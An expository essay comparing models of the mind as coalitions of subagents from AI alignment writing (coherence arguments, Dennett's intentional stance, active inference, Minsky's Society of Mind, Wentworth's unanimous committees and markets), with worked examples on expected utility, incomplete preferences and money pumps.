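# Minds as coalitions of subagents: models from AI alignment writing compared with active inference

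## One agent or many: the background

A man sets his alarm for six so that he can run before work. At six he turns it off and goes back to sleep, and at eight he is annoyed with himself. One can describe him as a single agent who changed his mind, or as at least two agents, one who set the alarm and one who turned it off. People use the second kind of description without any theory when they say that part of them wanted to get up. The question is whether it captures something about the man that the first leaves out, or is only a manner of speaking.

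Since about 2018, several writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) have argued that the second description is often the better one, for artificial minds as well as human ones. They model a mind as a group of *subagents*, parts that one can usefully describe as having beliefs and goals of their own. When one can usefully describe the whole group as an agent too, it is a *superagent*. Depending on the model, the subagents trade in a market, vote, bargain or pool their predictions. Most of the writers credit Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* as an influence. They argue against the view that a capable mind is, or will become, a single maximizer of expected utility, and several of them turn for help to active inference, a theory from neuroscience.

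### Expected utility

To maximize expected utility, an agent gives every possible outcome a value, judges how probable each outcome is under each action open to it, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. For an action a and outcomes o:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and u is the utility function, which gives each outcome its value. An *expected-utility maximizer* is an agent that always chooses an action with the highest EU for one fixed u. The units are arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding 100 to each doesn't change any choice.

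Suppose the man gives a good run a utility of 10, a long sleep 6 and an exhausting run 0. In the evening he thinks he has an 80% chance of a good run if he gets up, so getting up is worth 8 and sleeping in is worth 6. He sets the alarm. At six he notices a sore throat and lowers the chance to 50%. Getting up is now worth 5, so he goes back to sleep. His utility function is the same and only his probabilities have changed, so we don't need a second agent to explain the reversal. It is harder to explain if he learns nothing unexpected overnight and still reverses himself week after week, because no single set of utilities for those three outcomes fits both his evenings and his mornings.

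One can still describe the man as a single agent. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, since one can always write down a function that rates that history above every other. The man would then be someone who values setting alarms and ignoring them. But the theory then rules nothing out, unless one restricts the outcomes in advance to things such as sleep, fitness and money.

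### What the coherence arguments claim

The usual reason for expecting capable minds to approach this ideal is a set of *coherence arguments*, according to which an agent that does not maximize expected utility will waste resources or be open to exploitation. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because of the prestige, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the academic also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more. The dean offers a series of swaps at $20 each, always for a contract the academic prefers to the current one. After three swaps, the academic is back to the original contract and has lost $60.

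Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the general version of the argument that alignment writers rely on. He argues that many theorems support the same conclusion: if an agent avoids every self-defeating pattern of this kind, an observer can treat it as weighing outcomes by consistent utilities and probabilities.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that any theorem establishes this. The best known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. It shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it likes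 X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, does not reverse its preference between them. Continuity means that no lottery is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. The theorem does not concern losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. To derive the four conditions from the risk of losing money, one needs arguments like the dean's, which have premises that one can reject.

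AI Impacts concludes, more modestly, that incoherence puts some pressure on an agent to reform, but that this pressure has an effect only if the agent can detect the fault, stands to lose enough to care, takes the loss as a reason to change and is able to alter its own preferences. This conclusion holds up fairly well against Thornley's criticism. The same page illustrates the waste incoherence causes with two people who want to go to different places and keep changing seats, and so don't get as far in any direction as either would alone.

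### Unranked pairs

Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has not ranked them, and adding a small bonus to one option shows which. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars each has no preference, but will take whichever pot gains an eleventh dollar, so they were indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may well not give them one. In that case they have not ranked the two, and an agent with any such unranked pair has *incomplete preferences*, which no utility function can represent.

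This agent could also lose money to a money pump, though its preferences never require it to. Suppose it starts with the egg. Its preferences allow it to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar, which leaves it a dollar worse off. Thornley proposes a policy that prevents this loss, under which the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent would keep the album. It never has to act against a preference to follow this policy if its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows in advance what trades are coming and can reason backwards from them.

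Gustafsson disagrees. He argues that the original egg is no longer on offer by the time of the second swap, so having passed it up is a sunk cost, and only the options still open should guide the choice. He concludes that rationality does require completeness. The dispute is over whether a choice may depend on options that are no longer available. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, the question for alignment is what advanced systems will do. There, Thornley needs to assume only that a system could keep a record of what it has refused, which seems a modest assumption.

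We would expect a group to have incomplete preferences. If one subagent prefers the egg, another prefers the album, and the group trades only when both agree, then the group has no ranking between the two items, and adding a dollar to either doesn't create one. John Wentworth's models of subagents as a committee and as a market build on this point.

### The intentional stance

The definitions of subagent and superagent both depend on the words "usefully describe", and the working test behind those words comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on the assumption that the system will do what it was designed to do, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether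 it runs on a spring or a battery. The *intentional stance* involves treating the system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs.

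One objection is that everything would then qualify. Dennett observed that the lectern in a lecture hall behaves exactly like an agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He answered that this attribution gives us no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and made up beliefs and desires to suit. With people and chess computers, the stance often yields predictions that no other practical method can. Dennett argued that even observers who could predict everything from physics would miss real patterns without it. He imagined Martians who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors, but who did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

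Dennett held that one such pattern in a system does not exclude another, so a person and a part of that person could both pass the test. He also conceded that the stance gives no stable result when people contradict or deceive themselves, and that there may then be no fact about exactly what they believe. Subagent writers are interested in these cases, and bet that describing the parts will work where describing the whole fails. As with the lectern, positing a sleep-loving part of the man only after each lie-in explains nothing. The part is worth positing if its supposed goals also lead to correct forecasts, for instance that he will fail to get up more often on cold mornings and less often once the alarm is on the other side of the room.

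### Active inference

Expected utility theory takes an agent's beliefs and goals as given. *Active inference*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, starts earlier, with a brain that tries to predict its sensory input. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who draws on the theory, explains the idea in Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 podcast interview. On this view, the brain is always running a model of the world that predicts what the receptors will register, and the signal passed inward is mainly the *prediction error*, the difference between the prediction and the actual input. In the older picture of perception, signals enter at the eye and pass inward through layers that extract increasingly abstract features.

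The model is a *generative model*, which *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) defines as the joint probability of observable consequences and their hidden causes. One usually writes it as a product:

P(o, s) = P(o | s) × P(s)

Here P(s), the prior, is the probability of the cause s before any evidence, and P(o | s), the likelihood, is the probability of observing o if s is the cause. For the man in bed, s might be rain and o a drumming on the window. In a hierarchical model, each level predicts the level below it. The idea of a wet morning predicts drumming, the drumming predicts a pattern of sound, and whatever a lower level cannot account for is passed back up as error.

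An error shifts a belief by an amount that depends on *precision*, the weight a signal carries. In the simplest models, precision is one divided by the signal's variance. Suppose the man expects his bedroom to be 18 degrees and the air on his face suggests 14. If the expectation has precision 1 and the signal precision 3, his belief moves three quarters of the way, to 15 degrees. If he is half asleep and the signal's precision drops to one third, it moves only a quarter of the way, to 17.

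All this adjustment reduces *free energy*, an upper bound on how surprising the observations are. *Scaling active inference* (2019) measures surprise as −ln P(o), which is large when the observation has a low probability under the model. An agent can lower free energy by revising its beliefs (perception) or the model itself (learning). It can also act to change the world, and so its observations, as *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) describes.

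The last option, acting to make a prediction true, is the bold part of the theory. In Kulveit's example, he predicts that in a few seconds he will be holding a cup of tea. He isn't holding one yet, so there is an error, which he can remove either by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup. To pick it up, on this account, the brain infers which muscle positions are most likely given that he will be holding the cup, and the lower levels fill in the detail. A goal is then a prediction that the brain acts to fulfill instead of revising. Kulveit notes that without some further ingredient, such a creature would merely seek out a predictable environment. The standard remedy is what the literature calls fixed priors. For example, evolution has set the expectation of a normal body temperature so firmly that a cold animal warms itself instead of revising the expectation. Learned expectations,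 such as wearing a sweater outdoors at ten degrees, then come to work as goals too.

Filan, the interviewer, was not fully persuaded. He asked why someone who only needs to match the prediction of seeing a cup wouldn't just look at a picture of one. We should revise our beliefs, but not our desires, when they don't match the world, and using a single rule for both threatens to blur that difference. Fixed priors partly answer this objection because they determine which predictions can be revised, but much of the explanation then depends on those priors, which the theory has to take from elsewhere. Kulveit considers the claim that brains predict their input fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but he regards the extension to action as disputed and thinks the attempt to cover all living things may be too ambitious. That attempt relies on Markov blankets, which are sets of variables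 that, once known, make a system's inside and outside statistically independent.

### From predictions to utilities

If goals are predictions, then an agent's goals form a probability distribution over outcomes. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) describes it as the distribution from which the agent wants its observations to come. Taking the natural logarithm of each probability turns it into a utility function. Here is a possible distribution C for the man with the alarm clock:

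| Outcome | Preferred probability C(o) | Utility ln C(o) |
|---|---|---|
| Good run | 0.70 | −0.357 |
| Long sleep | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Exhausting run | 0.05 | −2.996 |

The negative signs don't matter, because adding the same constant to every utility changes no choice. With the evening's odds of 80 to 20, getting up scores 0.8 × (−0.357) + 0.2 × (−2.996), or about −0.88, which beats −1.386 for staying in bed. With odds of 50 to 50, getting up scores −1.68, so he stays in bed. Utilities can also be converted back into preferred probabilities by raising e to the power of each utility and rescaling the results to sum to one. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses the theory to design experiments, also treats the logarithm of a preferred probability as a reward.

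This leaves out the value of information. In active inference an agent favours plans with low *expected free energy*, which *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives, for a plan π, in a form that one can abbreviate as

G(π) = −(expected information gain + expected ln C(o))

Information gain is how much, on average, future observations will change the agent's beliefs about hidden states. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) notes that removing this term leaves expected utility, and that ignoring the preferences instead leaves a rule for curiosity and for designing experiments.

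Removing the information-gain term can change which plan the agent chooses. Suppose the hidden states are the three outcomes in the table and the man observes them without error. Information gain then equals the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their uncertainty beforehand. A plan that guarantees a good run has no entropy and gives G = 0.357. A plan that yields the three outcomes with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 has an expected log-probability of −0.746 and an entropy of 0.746, so G = 0. The full theory favours the second plan, which has the lower G, even though it sometimes leads to exhausting runs, whereas an expected-utility maximizer with the same preferences would take the guaranteed good run.

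Active inference becomes more like expected-utility maximization as preferences sharpen. Doubling the utilities doesn't change a maximizer's choices, but in active inference it squares the preferred probabilities and rescales them to roughly 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005, which gives preferences more weight relative to information. According to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), in the limit of this sharpening, with exact inference and known dynamics, the standard scheme maximizes reward only one step ahead, while a recursive version does so over any finite number of steps. An expected-utility maximizer that plans ahead also gathers information, because information improves its later choices. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) argues that the information term in expected free energy approximates the behaviour of such a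 planner.

### Description and mechanism

In discussing the coherence arguments, Yudkowsky cautions that an agent's choices can fit a consistent price even if the agent has no price in mind. The caution applies equally to subagents. He imagines Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as he can. If Robert succeeds, an observer can treat him as putting a consistent price on a life. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his choices. Robert may have no figure in mind. He may find the idea offensive and just rearrange the budget until he can't save any more lives.

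Similarly, the claim that a subagent description predicts behaviour well is separate from the claim that the mechanism, whether a brain or an artificial network, physically contains subagents. The man's lie-ins could come from two neural systems with different goals, or equally from one system that gives far too much weight to the nearest comfort, and a diary of his mornings might never distinguish the two. To support the descriptive claim, researchers would show that the subagent model forecasts new behaviour better than a one-agent model with as many adjustable assumptions. To support the mechanistic claim, they would need to find the component, weaken it, and check that one set of goals fades while the others stay.

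Dennett thought that the gap between behaviour and mechanism narrows as systems grow more complex. A thermostat's control mechanism would work just as well connected to a water tank or a train, so very little ties its states to heat. If it also had eyes, information about geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its insides could fill fewer other roles. A rich description that keeps succeeding therefore constrains the mechanism, but the mechanism may not divide where the description does. For alignment, this possible mismatch matters most when a system enters circumstances where nobody has observed it, because a division into subagents that fits its past behaviour will hold there only if something inside the system keeps producing the pattern.

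## Minsky's Society of Mind and what alignment writers took from it

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, wanted to explain the mechanism by which a mind could arise from parts that have no mind. He argued that the explanation has to end in parts without thoughts or feelings, because otherwise it is circular. If a small person inside the man with the alarm clock, which psychologists call a *homunculus*, decides whether he gets up, we still have to explain the small person.

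In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, Minsky defines an *agent* as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself. An agent in this sense needs no beliefs or goals, so most of his agents are not subagents in the alignment writers' sense. He defines an *agency* as a group of agents considered for what it can do as a unit, without regard to what each member does.

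### The child and the tower

Minsky's main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder is in control, but the job is too complicated for it alone, so it calls on three others. One chooses a place to start, one (Add) puts another block on the tower, and one decides whether the tower is high enough. Add calls Find, Get and Put, which rely on simpler agents such as See, Grasp, Move and Release. Builder makes towers as an agency, which includes the agents it calls on, but by itself it does little more than switch them on in the right order.

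The simple agents still have a lot to do. See has to recognize a block that other blocks partly hide, and Move has to guide the arm without hitting the top of the tower. Find must not pick a block that is holding the tower up. Minsky admits that Find would therefore have to "understand" the scene in terms of what it is trying to do, and that this calls for a further theory of understanding.

The example comes from a robot that Minsky, his collaborator Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. It looked at block structures through cameras and copied them with a mechanical hand. Push Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) quotes Minsky recalling that a working Builder took several years and hundreds of little programs. No method of seeing worked well by itself. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also needed knowledge of which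 objects were likely to be there. Minsky said that this experience, more than anything he had learned about psychology, led him to many of his ideas about societies of mind.

### When agencies conflict

Children also like to knock things down, so Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. In the section *Conflict*, a higher-level agent, Play-with-Blocks, has switched on both Builder and Wrecker, and they conflict over whether the tower is high enough. If the tower has six blocks, for example, Builder would keep going to ten, while Wrecker would smash it now.

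While Play-with-Blocks is strong, it can suppress its rivals, Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three come under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. As the deadlock between Builder and Wrecker continues, Play-with-Blocks weakens and suppresses its rivals less. If the deadlock isn't resolved soon, Play weakens too, and Eat or Sleep may take over. If Eat does, the child leaves the blocks to look for lunch.

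Under Minsky's *principle of noncompromise*, the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors, according to *Glossary of Terms*, an MIT page of definitions from the book. Neither side gets its way and a third agency takes control, whereas a compromise might have been to smash the tower at eight blocks.

The principle also covers conflicting evidence. When someone pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one, the water looks taller but thinner, and a young child may conclude there is more of it. In *Papert's Principle*, an extract from the book, Minsky adds an administrative agent called Appearance to the agents that compare quantities. Appearance reports "more" when the agent Tall is active and "less" when Thin is active. When both are active, it reports nothing and leaves the decision to other agencies, such as one that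 tracks whether anybody added water.

Noncompromise limits the time lost to indecision. The two people in AI Impacts' example who keep changing seats could do so all day, whereas in Minsky's scheme they would eventually lose the wheel to someone else. But Noncompromise also leaves the tower unfinished, which suits neither Builder nor Wrecker. Subagents that could foresee this would have a reason to settle early, but Minsky's agents have no foresight, so the prospect of losing control can't move them to make a deal.

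### Memory and supervision

Minsky describes remembering as putting part of the mind back into an earlier condition. He assumes that every agent is either fully on or fully off, so a *mental state* is a list of which agents are on. A *partial mental state* covers only some of the agents. A *K-line*, which he first described in a 1980 paper, restores a partial state by switching on the agents that were active before.

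Suppose See, Grasp, Move and Thirst were all active yesterday when the child got a tall tower to stand. A K-line that covers only the first three will return her to the way of working that succeeded, whether or not she is thirsty today. Minsky thought partial states explain how a person can have several ideas in mind at once, since each idea can occupy a different group of agents. The K-line restores a way of acting. It doesn't record that yesterday's tower stood or how likely a similar one is to stand today, so any belief about towers has to come from somewhere else.

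In the section *B-Brains*, Minsky describes supervision by dividing the brain in two. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain connects only to the A-brain. B can learn to recognize patterns in A's activity and apply simple remedies. If A keeps repeating itself, B stops it. If A is lost in detail, B makes it take a higher-level view, and if A does something that B rates as good, B makes A remember it. Minsky compares B to a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without knowing the details of the client's profession.

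If the child puts a block on the same crooked spot five times and it falls off each time, B can interrupt without knowing what a tower is. But because B doesn't know A's goals, it can't tell useful repetition from useless repetition. Minsky's example is someone adding up a long column of numbers, which looks like a loop to B. B interferes, and the person finds it hard to concentrate and complains of being bored. Minsky adds that a C-brain could watch B, and so on upwards, and that the whole system might become unstable if A and B watch each other too closely.

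### Why the agents have no beliefs or utilities

An agent such as Grasp doesn't rank outcomes or estimate probabilities, so the formula for expected utility doesn't apply to it. Minsky deliberately gave Grasp no beliefs or preferences, because he would then have had to explain those too.

Minsky's larger agencies come closer to being subagents. He borrows the idea of a *difference-engine* from Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon's theory of human problem solving. A difference-engine is an agency that contains a description of a desired state and acts to make the present state more like it. Minsky defines a goal as that description, and notes that a person's agencies may have different goals without the person being aware of it. Some of these agencies might well count as subagents under Dennett's test.

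A goal of this kind is still not a utility function, because it sets a target without specifying how much other outcomes are worth. If Builder's goal is a ten-block tower, we can't infer whether the child would prefer eight blocks for certain to an even chance of ten or four, or how many blocks would make up for a late lunch. Minsky's theory also includes something like beliefs, in the form of *default assumptions*, which hold until more specific information displaces them. These have no probabilities, so the theory has no general rule for how much evidence it takes to displace one.

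This makes the theory weak at prediction. Suppose someone offers the child a sweet for every block above six. If she likes sweets, an expected-utility model predicts taller towers, and with numbers for her tastes and skill it predicts how much taller. On Minsky's account, the offer might strengthen Builder, or it might arouse Eat and end the game. The conflict between Builder and Wrecker is just as hard to predict. We can say that Builder won if the tower grows, that Wrecker won if it falls, and that noncompromise was the cause if the child wanders off. But we can give these explanations only after the fact, as with the beliefs Dennett jokingly attributed to his lectern.

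Noncompromise implies one rough prediction, that the longer the child hesitates over the tower, the more likely she is to give up on blocks altogether. An observer could test this by timing her hesitation, but a child who was getting tired would behave the same way, so a positive result would be only weak evidence for Minsky's account.

### Many mechanisms, few tests

The main criticism of the book is that it offers dozens of mechanisms and hardly any way to check them. A blog post, *minsky society of mind at 40* (2026), counts 270 essays and no experiments, equations or data. It adds that the 1991 reviews in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* treated the book as philosophy rather than science.

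Minsky conceded part of this in his glossary, where he wrote that nobody had yet simulated the book's theories, partly because older computers were too small and slow, and partly because the theories "are not specified clearly enough". In his account of conflict, for example, agents are either on or off, yet a long quarrel is supposed to weaken Play-with-Blocks by degrees. One could reconcile the two by measuring an agency's strength by how many of its members are on, but a programmer would have to make that choice, and other choices would make the simulated child behave differently. Another example is the *censor*, an agent that suppresses other agents. Minsky suspected that such agents may make up most of human memory, but granted that it is hard to study what people do not think.

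Faster computers have removed one of Minsky's two excuses. The other remained in 2003, when Singh wrote that few people had tried to implement very much of the theory. Some readers instead remember people trying to code it and failing. Failed attempts would count against Minsky, but a lack of attempts leaves the question open. The robot is evidence that a Builder can work, but a hierarchy of small programs is the least controversial part of the book. The robot doesn't test K-lines, B-brains or noncompromise.

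Minsky replied that critics were asking for the wrong kind of theory. *A Minsky Bibliography*, an annotated list of his work, summarizes a 1990 essay in which he argues that AI is unlike the theory of circuits or electromagnetism, and that researchers should stop looking for a unifying principle and build systems out of diverse components, each with its own justification. He had already defended the book's untidiness in its prologue, arguing that much of the mind's power comes from the messy ways its agents connect, as we should expect of something that evolved. He also presented the book as a sketch, to fill in later and correct where it was wrong.

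This answers anyone who wanted one equation for the mind, but it responds poorly to the complaint about tests. A theory with fifty separate mechanisms needs more tests than a theory with one, and a sketch is useful only if somebody fills in the details.

### Who took what from the book

Alignment writers have borrowed less from Minsky than frequent comparisons with him suggest. Richard Ngo acknowledges the clearest debt. When he set out his theory of coalitional agency in 2025, he wrote that the idea of agents made of subagents, themselves made of smaller subagents, was not new, and called it the core premise of *The Society of Mind*.

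That is right about the hierarchy but less accurate about the agents. Minsky's levels have to get simpler on the way down until nothing agent-like remains, while Ngo is looking for a theory that applies in the same way at every level, from parts of a person up to companies and countries. Minsky was wary of comparing minds to human groups. In the *Glossary and Bibliography*, he explains that he reserved the word "community" for groups of people so as not to suggest that a mind resembles a human community in any particular way. Ngo takes the general premise from Minsky but builds his theory from expected utility and active inference, without using K-lines or B-brains.

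Jan Kulveit mentions Minsky mostly to distinguish his own model from Minsky's. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), he claims no originality for dividing the mind into parts, which he says dozens of earlier schemes do. From what he calls a very shallow review, he finds that psychologists tend to describe the parts as almost fully human subpersonalities. He considers these too complex, since explaining humans as compositions of humans is not much use for alignment. Minsky's agents, by contrast, often seem to him too simple, comparable to individual logic gates.

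The comparison fits Grasp better than Play-with-Blocks, which has rivals and subordinates and can lose control of the child. Still, Kulveit identifies a real gap. He suspects that utility functions describe the mind's subsystems better than the whole mind, so he needs parts big enough to have something like preferences but small enough to explain a person. Minsky's difference-engine is about the right size. It resembles the subprograms in Kulveit's own model, which track a variable such as hunger or social status and signal an error when it departs from the desired state. But Kulveit credits this model to predictive processing and active inference, and his thinking about minds to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, so he does not seem to have taken it from Minsky.

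Kaj Sotala's *Sequence introduction* names neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation as the sources of his multiagent model of human psychology. The works and schools it lists include *Consciousness and the Brain*, a book about how information becomes available across the brain, and Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats a person as a set of interacting parts, but not Minsky. A reader, David Chapman, raised the similarity and asked whether Sotala had read *The Society of Mind*, which Chapman described as drawing heavily on ideas from psychotherapy. Sotala replied that he had looked at the beginning before writing his post on Internal Family Systems. He had come across the tower of blocks, thought the subagents very low-level and the book reminiscent of 1980s AI, and decided that it wasn't the most useful thing to read.

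Some of the similarity may come from a shared source, Freud. Minsky notes that censors were prominent in Freud's theories, and the therapists Sotala draws on also work with parts of the mind that keep things out of awareness. Sotala could have arrived at a similar picture through these therapists without reading past Minsky's first chapter.

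## John Wentworth's committee and market of subagents

Minsky's agents are too simple to have preferences, but the subagents in *Why Subagents?* (2019), by the independent AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, are utility maximizers. Wentworth asks what a system's choices must look like if nobody can exploit it, and leaves aside what the subagents are made of. He argues that a group of maximizers fits such choices in many cases where a single maximizer does not.

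### Pizza preferences as a graph

Wentworth imagines an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has. We can draw each pizza as a point and each preference as an arrow towards the better pizza. Arrows run from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both. The agent prefers pizza A to pizza B exactly when a path of arrows leads from B to A. No path connects pepperoni and mushroom in either direction, so the agent's preferences are incomplete.

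Wentworth's agent refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent agent would make both swaps as long as they were free. It also differs from Thornley's agent with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, which was free to make such swaps and so needed a special policy to avoid losing money. Wentworth's agent keeps what it has when it lacks a preference, so it would never trade the egg for the album.

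Wentworth calls preferences consistent if their graph contains no cycle. If the agent then accepts only swaps that follow the arrows, each swap leaves it with something it prefers to everything it held before, so it can never return to a pizza it gave up. This also protects its money if each point includes the agent's cash. Mushroom with $9 and mushroom with $10 are then separate points, with an arrow from the $9 point to the $10 point. A money pump would need a path of arrows back from the $10 point to the $9 point, completing a cycle like the one that cost the academic $60.

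If a graph has no cycles, we can order its points so that every arrow points forward, as in cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. Numbering the positions from 0 to 3 gives what Wentworth calls a *weak utility function*, because whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number. But we could equally well put mushroom before pepperoni. The first numbering suggests that the agent would trade pepperoni for mushroom and the second suggests the reverse, but the agent will do neither. Wentworth objects that using weak utility means assuming the two have a ranking we haven't discovered yet, when there may be nothing to discover beyond the agent's refusal to swap them.

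### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's alternative is a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. For example, one member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushroom, and the other wants mushroom and doesn't care about pepperoni.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's utility | Mushroom member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

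If we read each row as a pair of coordinates, the four pizzas are the corners of a square. The committee accepts any move that goes up, right or both, and rejects any move that goes down or left. Moving from pepperoni at (1, 0) to mushroom at (0, 1) lowers the pepperoni member's score by a point, so that member vetoes it. The mushroom member vetoes the move back.

Wentworth claims that for any consistent preferences over finitely many options, some unanimous committee makes the same choices. To prove this, we can give each possible line from the previous section's sorting its own committee member, whose utility for an option is the option's position in that line. If the agent prefers B to A, B comes later in every line, so every member approves the change from A to B. If it prefers neither, some lines put A later and others put B later, so whichever way the swap goes, at least one member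 vetoes it.

This committee may be larger than necessary. The minimum number of members is the graph's *order dimension*, which is also the smallest number of coordinates that can reproduce its arrows. The pizza graph has order dimension 2, because a single member would have to rank pepperoni against mushroom or be indifferent between them. With infinitely many options, the order dimension can be infinite.

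More toppings require more members. Suppose there are also olives, and the agent accepts a change only if it keeps every topping it has. Some member must then veto swapping a mushroom-only pizza for one with everything except mushroom, and the same goes for pepperoni and olives. No member can cast two of these vetoes. Adding olives can't make a pizza worse for any member, so a member who ranked mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives would also rank it above pepperoni alone. If that member also cast the pepperoni veto, they would have to rank pepperoni alone above mushroom alone, which is a contradiction. Three toppings therefore need three members. Ten toppings make 1,024 possible pizzas but need only ten members, which is a compact description of an agent that cares about ten things. A person who cares about thousands of things in this way, however, would need thousands of subagents.

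The committee also leaves some choices open. If the agent has a cheese pizza and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni or mushroom, the committee would approve either swap, and the model doesn't determine which one the agent takes.

### Hidden state

Wentworth thinks missing preferences matter mainly because of *path dependence*, meaning that a system's preferences depend on how it reached its present position. In his example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences look cyclical to an observer who records only the current city.

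The cycle disappears once we include the traveller's starting point in the state. Splitting each city by starting point gives four states and two arrows, one from Boston to New York for a traveller from DC and one from New York to Boston for a traveller from Philadelphia. No arrow connects the DC pair to the Philadelphia pair, since travelling between New York and Boston doesn't change where the journey began. The starting point is an example of *hidden state*, an internal variable that affects later choices but isn't visible in the outward situation. Wentworth points out that we can always split states this way until the preferences no longer depend on the route, and then find a committee for the enlarged graph.

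A committee of two can represent the traveller. Both members prefer New York after DC and Boston after Philadelphia, but one ranks both Philadelphia states above both DC states, and the other does the opposite. Together they would veto any change of starting point. But nobody can offer the traveller such a change, so a single utility function could predict every choice the traveller faces by giving 1 to the preferred city for each starting point and 0 to the other. Hidden state alone therefore doesn't require a committee. The case for a committee is stronger when outside offers can alter the hidden state and the system resists some of the alterations, as in a market.

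### Why a market has no utility function

Wentworth describes financial markets as the classic example of a system that is hard to exploit, yet they have no utility function in general. Economists would say such a market has no *representative agent*, a single utility maximizer whose choices would match the market's. Wentworth attributes this to the distribution of wealth among traders, which acts as hidden state.

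Consider a market with two traders and two goods, X and Y. Trader 1 always spends 80% of their wealth on X and 20% on Y, and trader 2 does the reverse. Both are ordinary maximizers. Trader 1's utility function is 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln y, where x and y are the amounts that trader owns, and trader 2's has the weights the other way round. If trader 1 holds a fraction w of all the wealth, the share that the market as a whole spends on X is

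0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w

Suppose both goods cost $1 and the traders have $100 between them. If they have $50 each, trader 1 spends $40 on X and trader 2 spends $10, so 50% of the money goes to X. If trader 1 has $75 and trader 2 has $25, they spend $60 and $5 on X, so 65% goes to X. The prices and the total budget are the same in both cases, so a single maximizer with one favourite bundle would have bought the same bundle both times.

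Whether the market accepts a fixed offer also depends on how wealth is divided between the traders. Suppose the traders together own 50 units of each good. If wealth is evenly split, one unit of X is worth one unit of Y inside the market, so the traders will sell an outsider a unit of X for 1.5 units of Y but refuse to buy one at that rate. If trader 1 owns three quarters of everything, a unit of X is worth 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, units of Y, so the traders will buy at 1.5 and refuse to sell. No utility function over the market's total holdings could produce both patterns.

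Wealth can also shift without anyone giving it away. Suppose the traders start with $50 each and foresee no price changes. The price of Y stays at $1, while the price of X goes from $1 to $2, then to $4, and back to $1. At each new price, the traders deal with outsiders to restore their usual 80/20 split. Trader 1 finishes with $64.80 and trader 2 with $61.20. If the price of X instead goes from $1 to $4, then to $2 and back to $1, trader 1 finishes with $61.20 and trader 2 with $64.80. Both routes end with the same prices and a total wealth of $126, but the market puts 50.9% into X after the first and 49.1% after the second. This small difference accumulates with repetition, and after ten trips round the first route, trader 1 would have about 64% of the wealth and the market would put about 58% into X.

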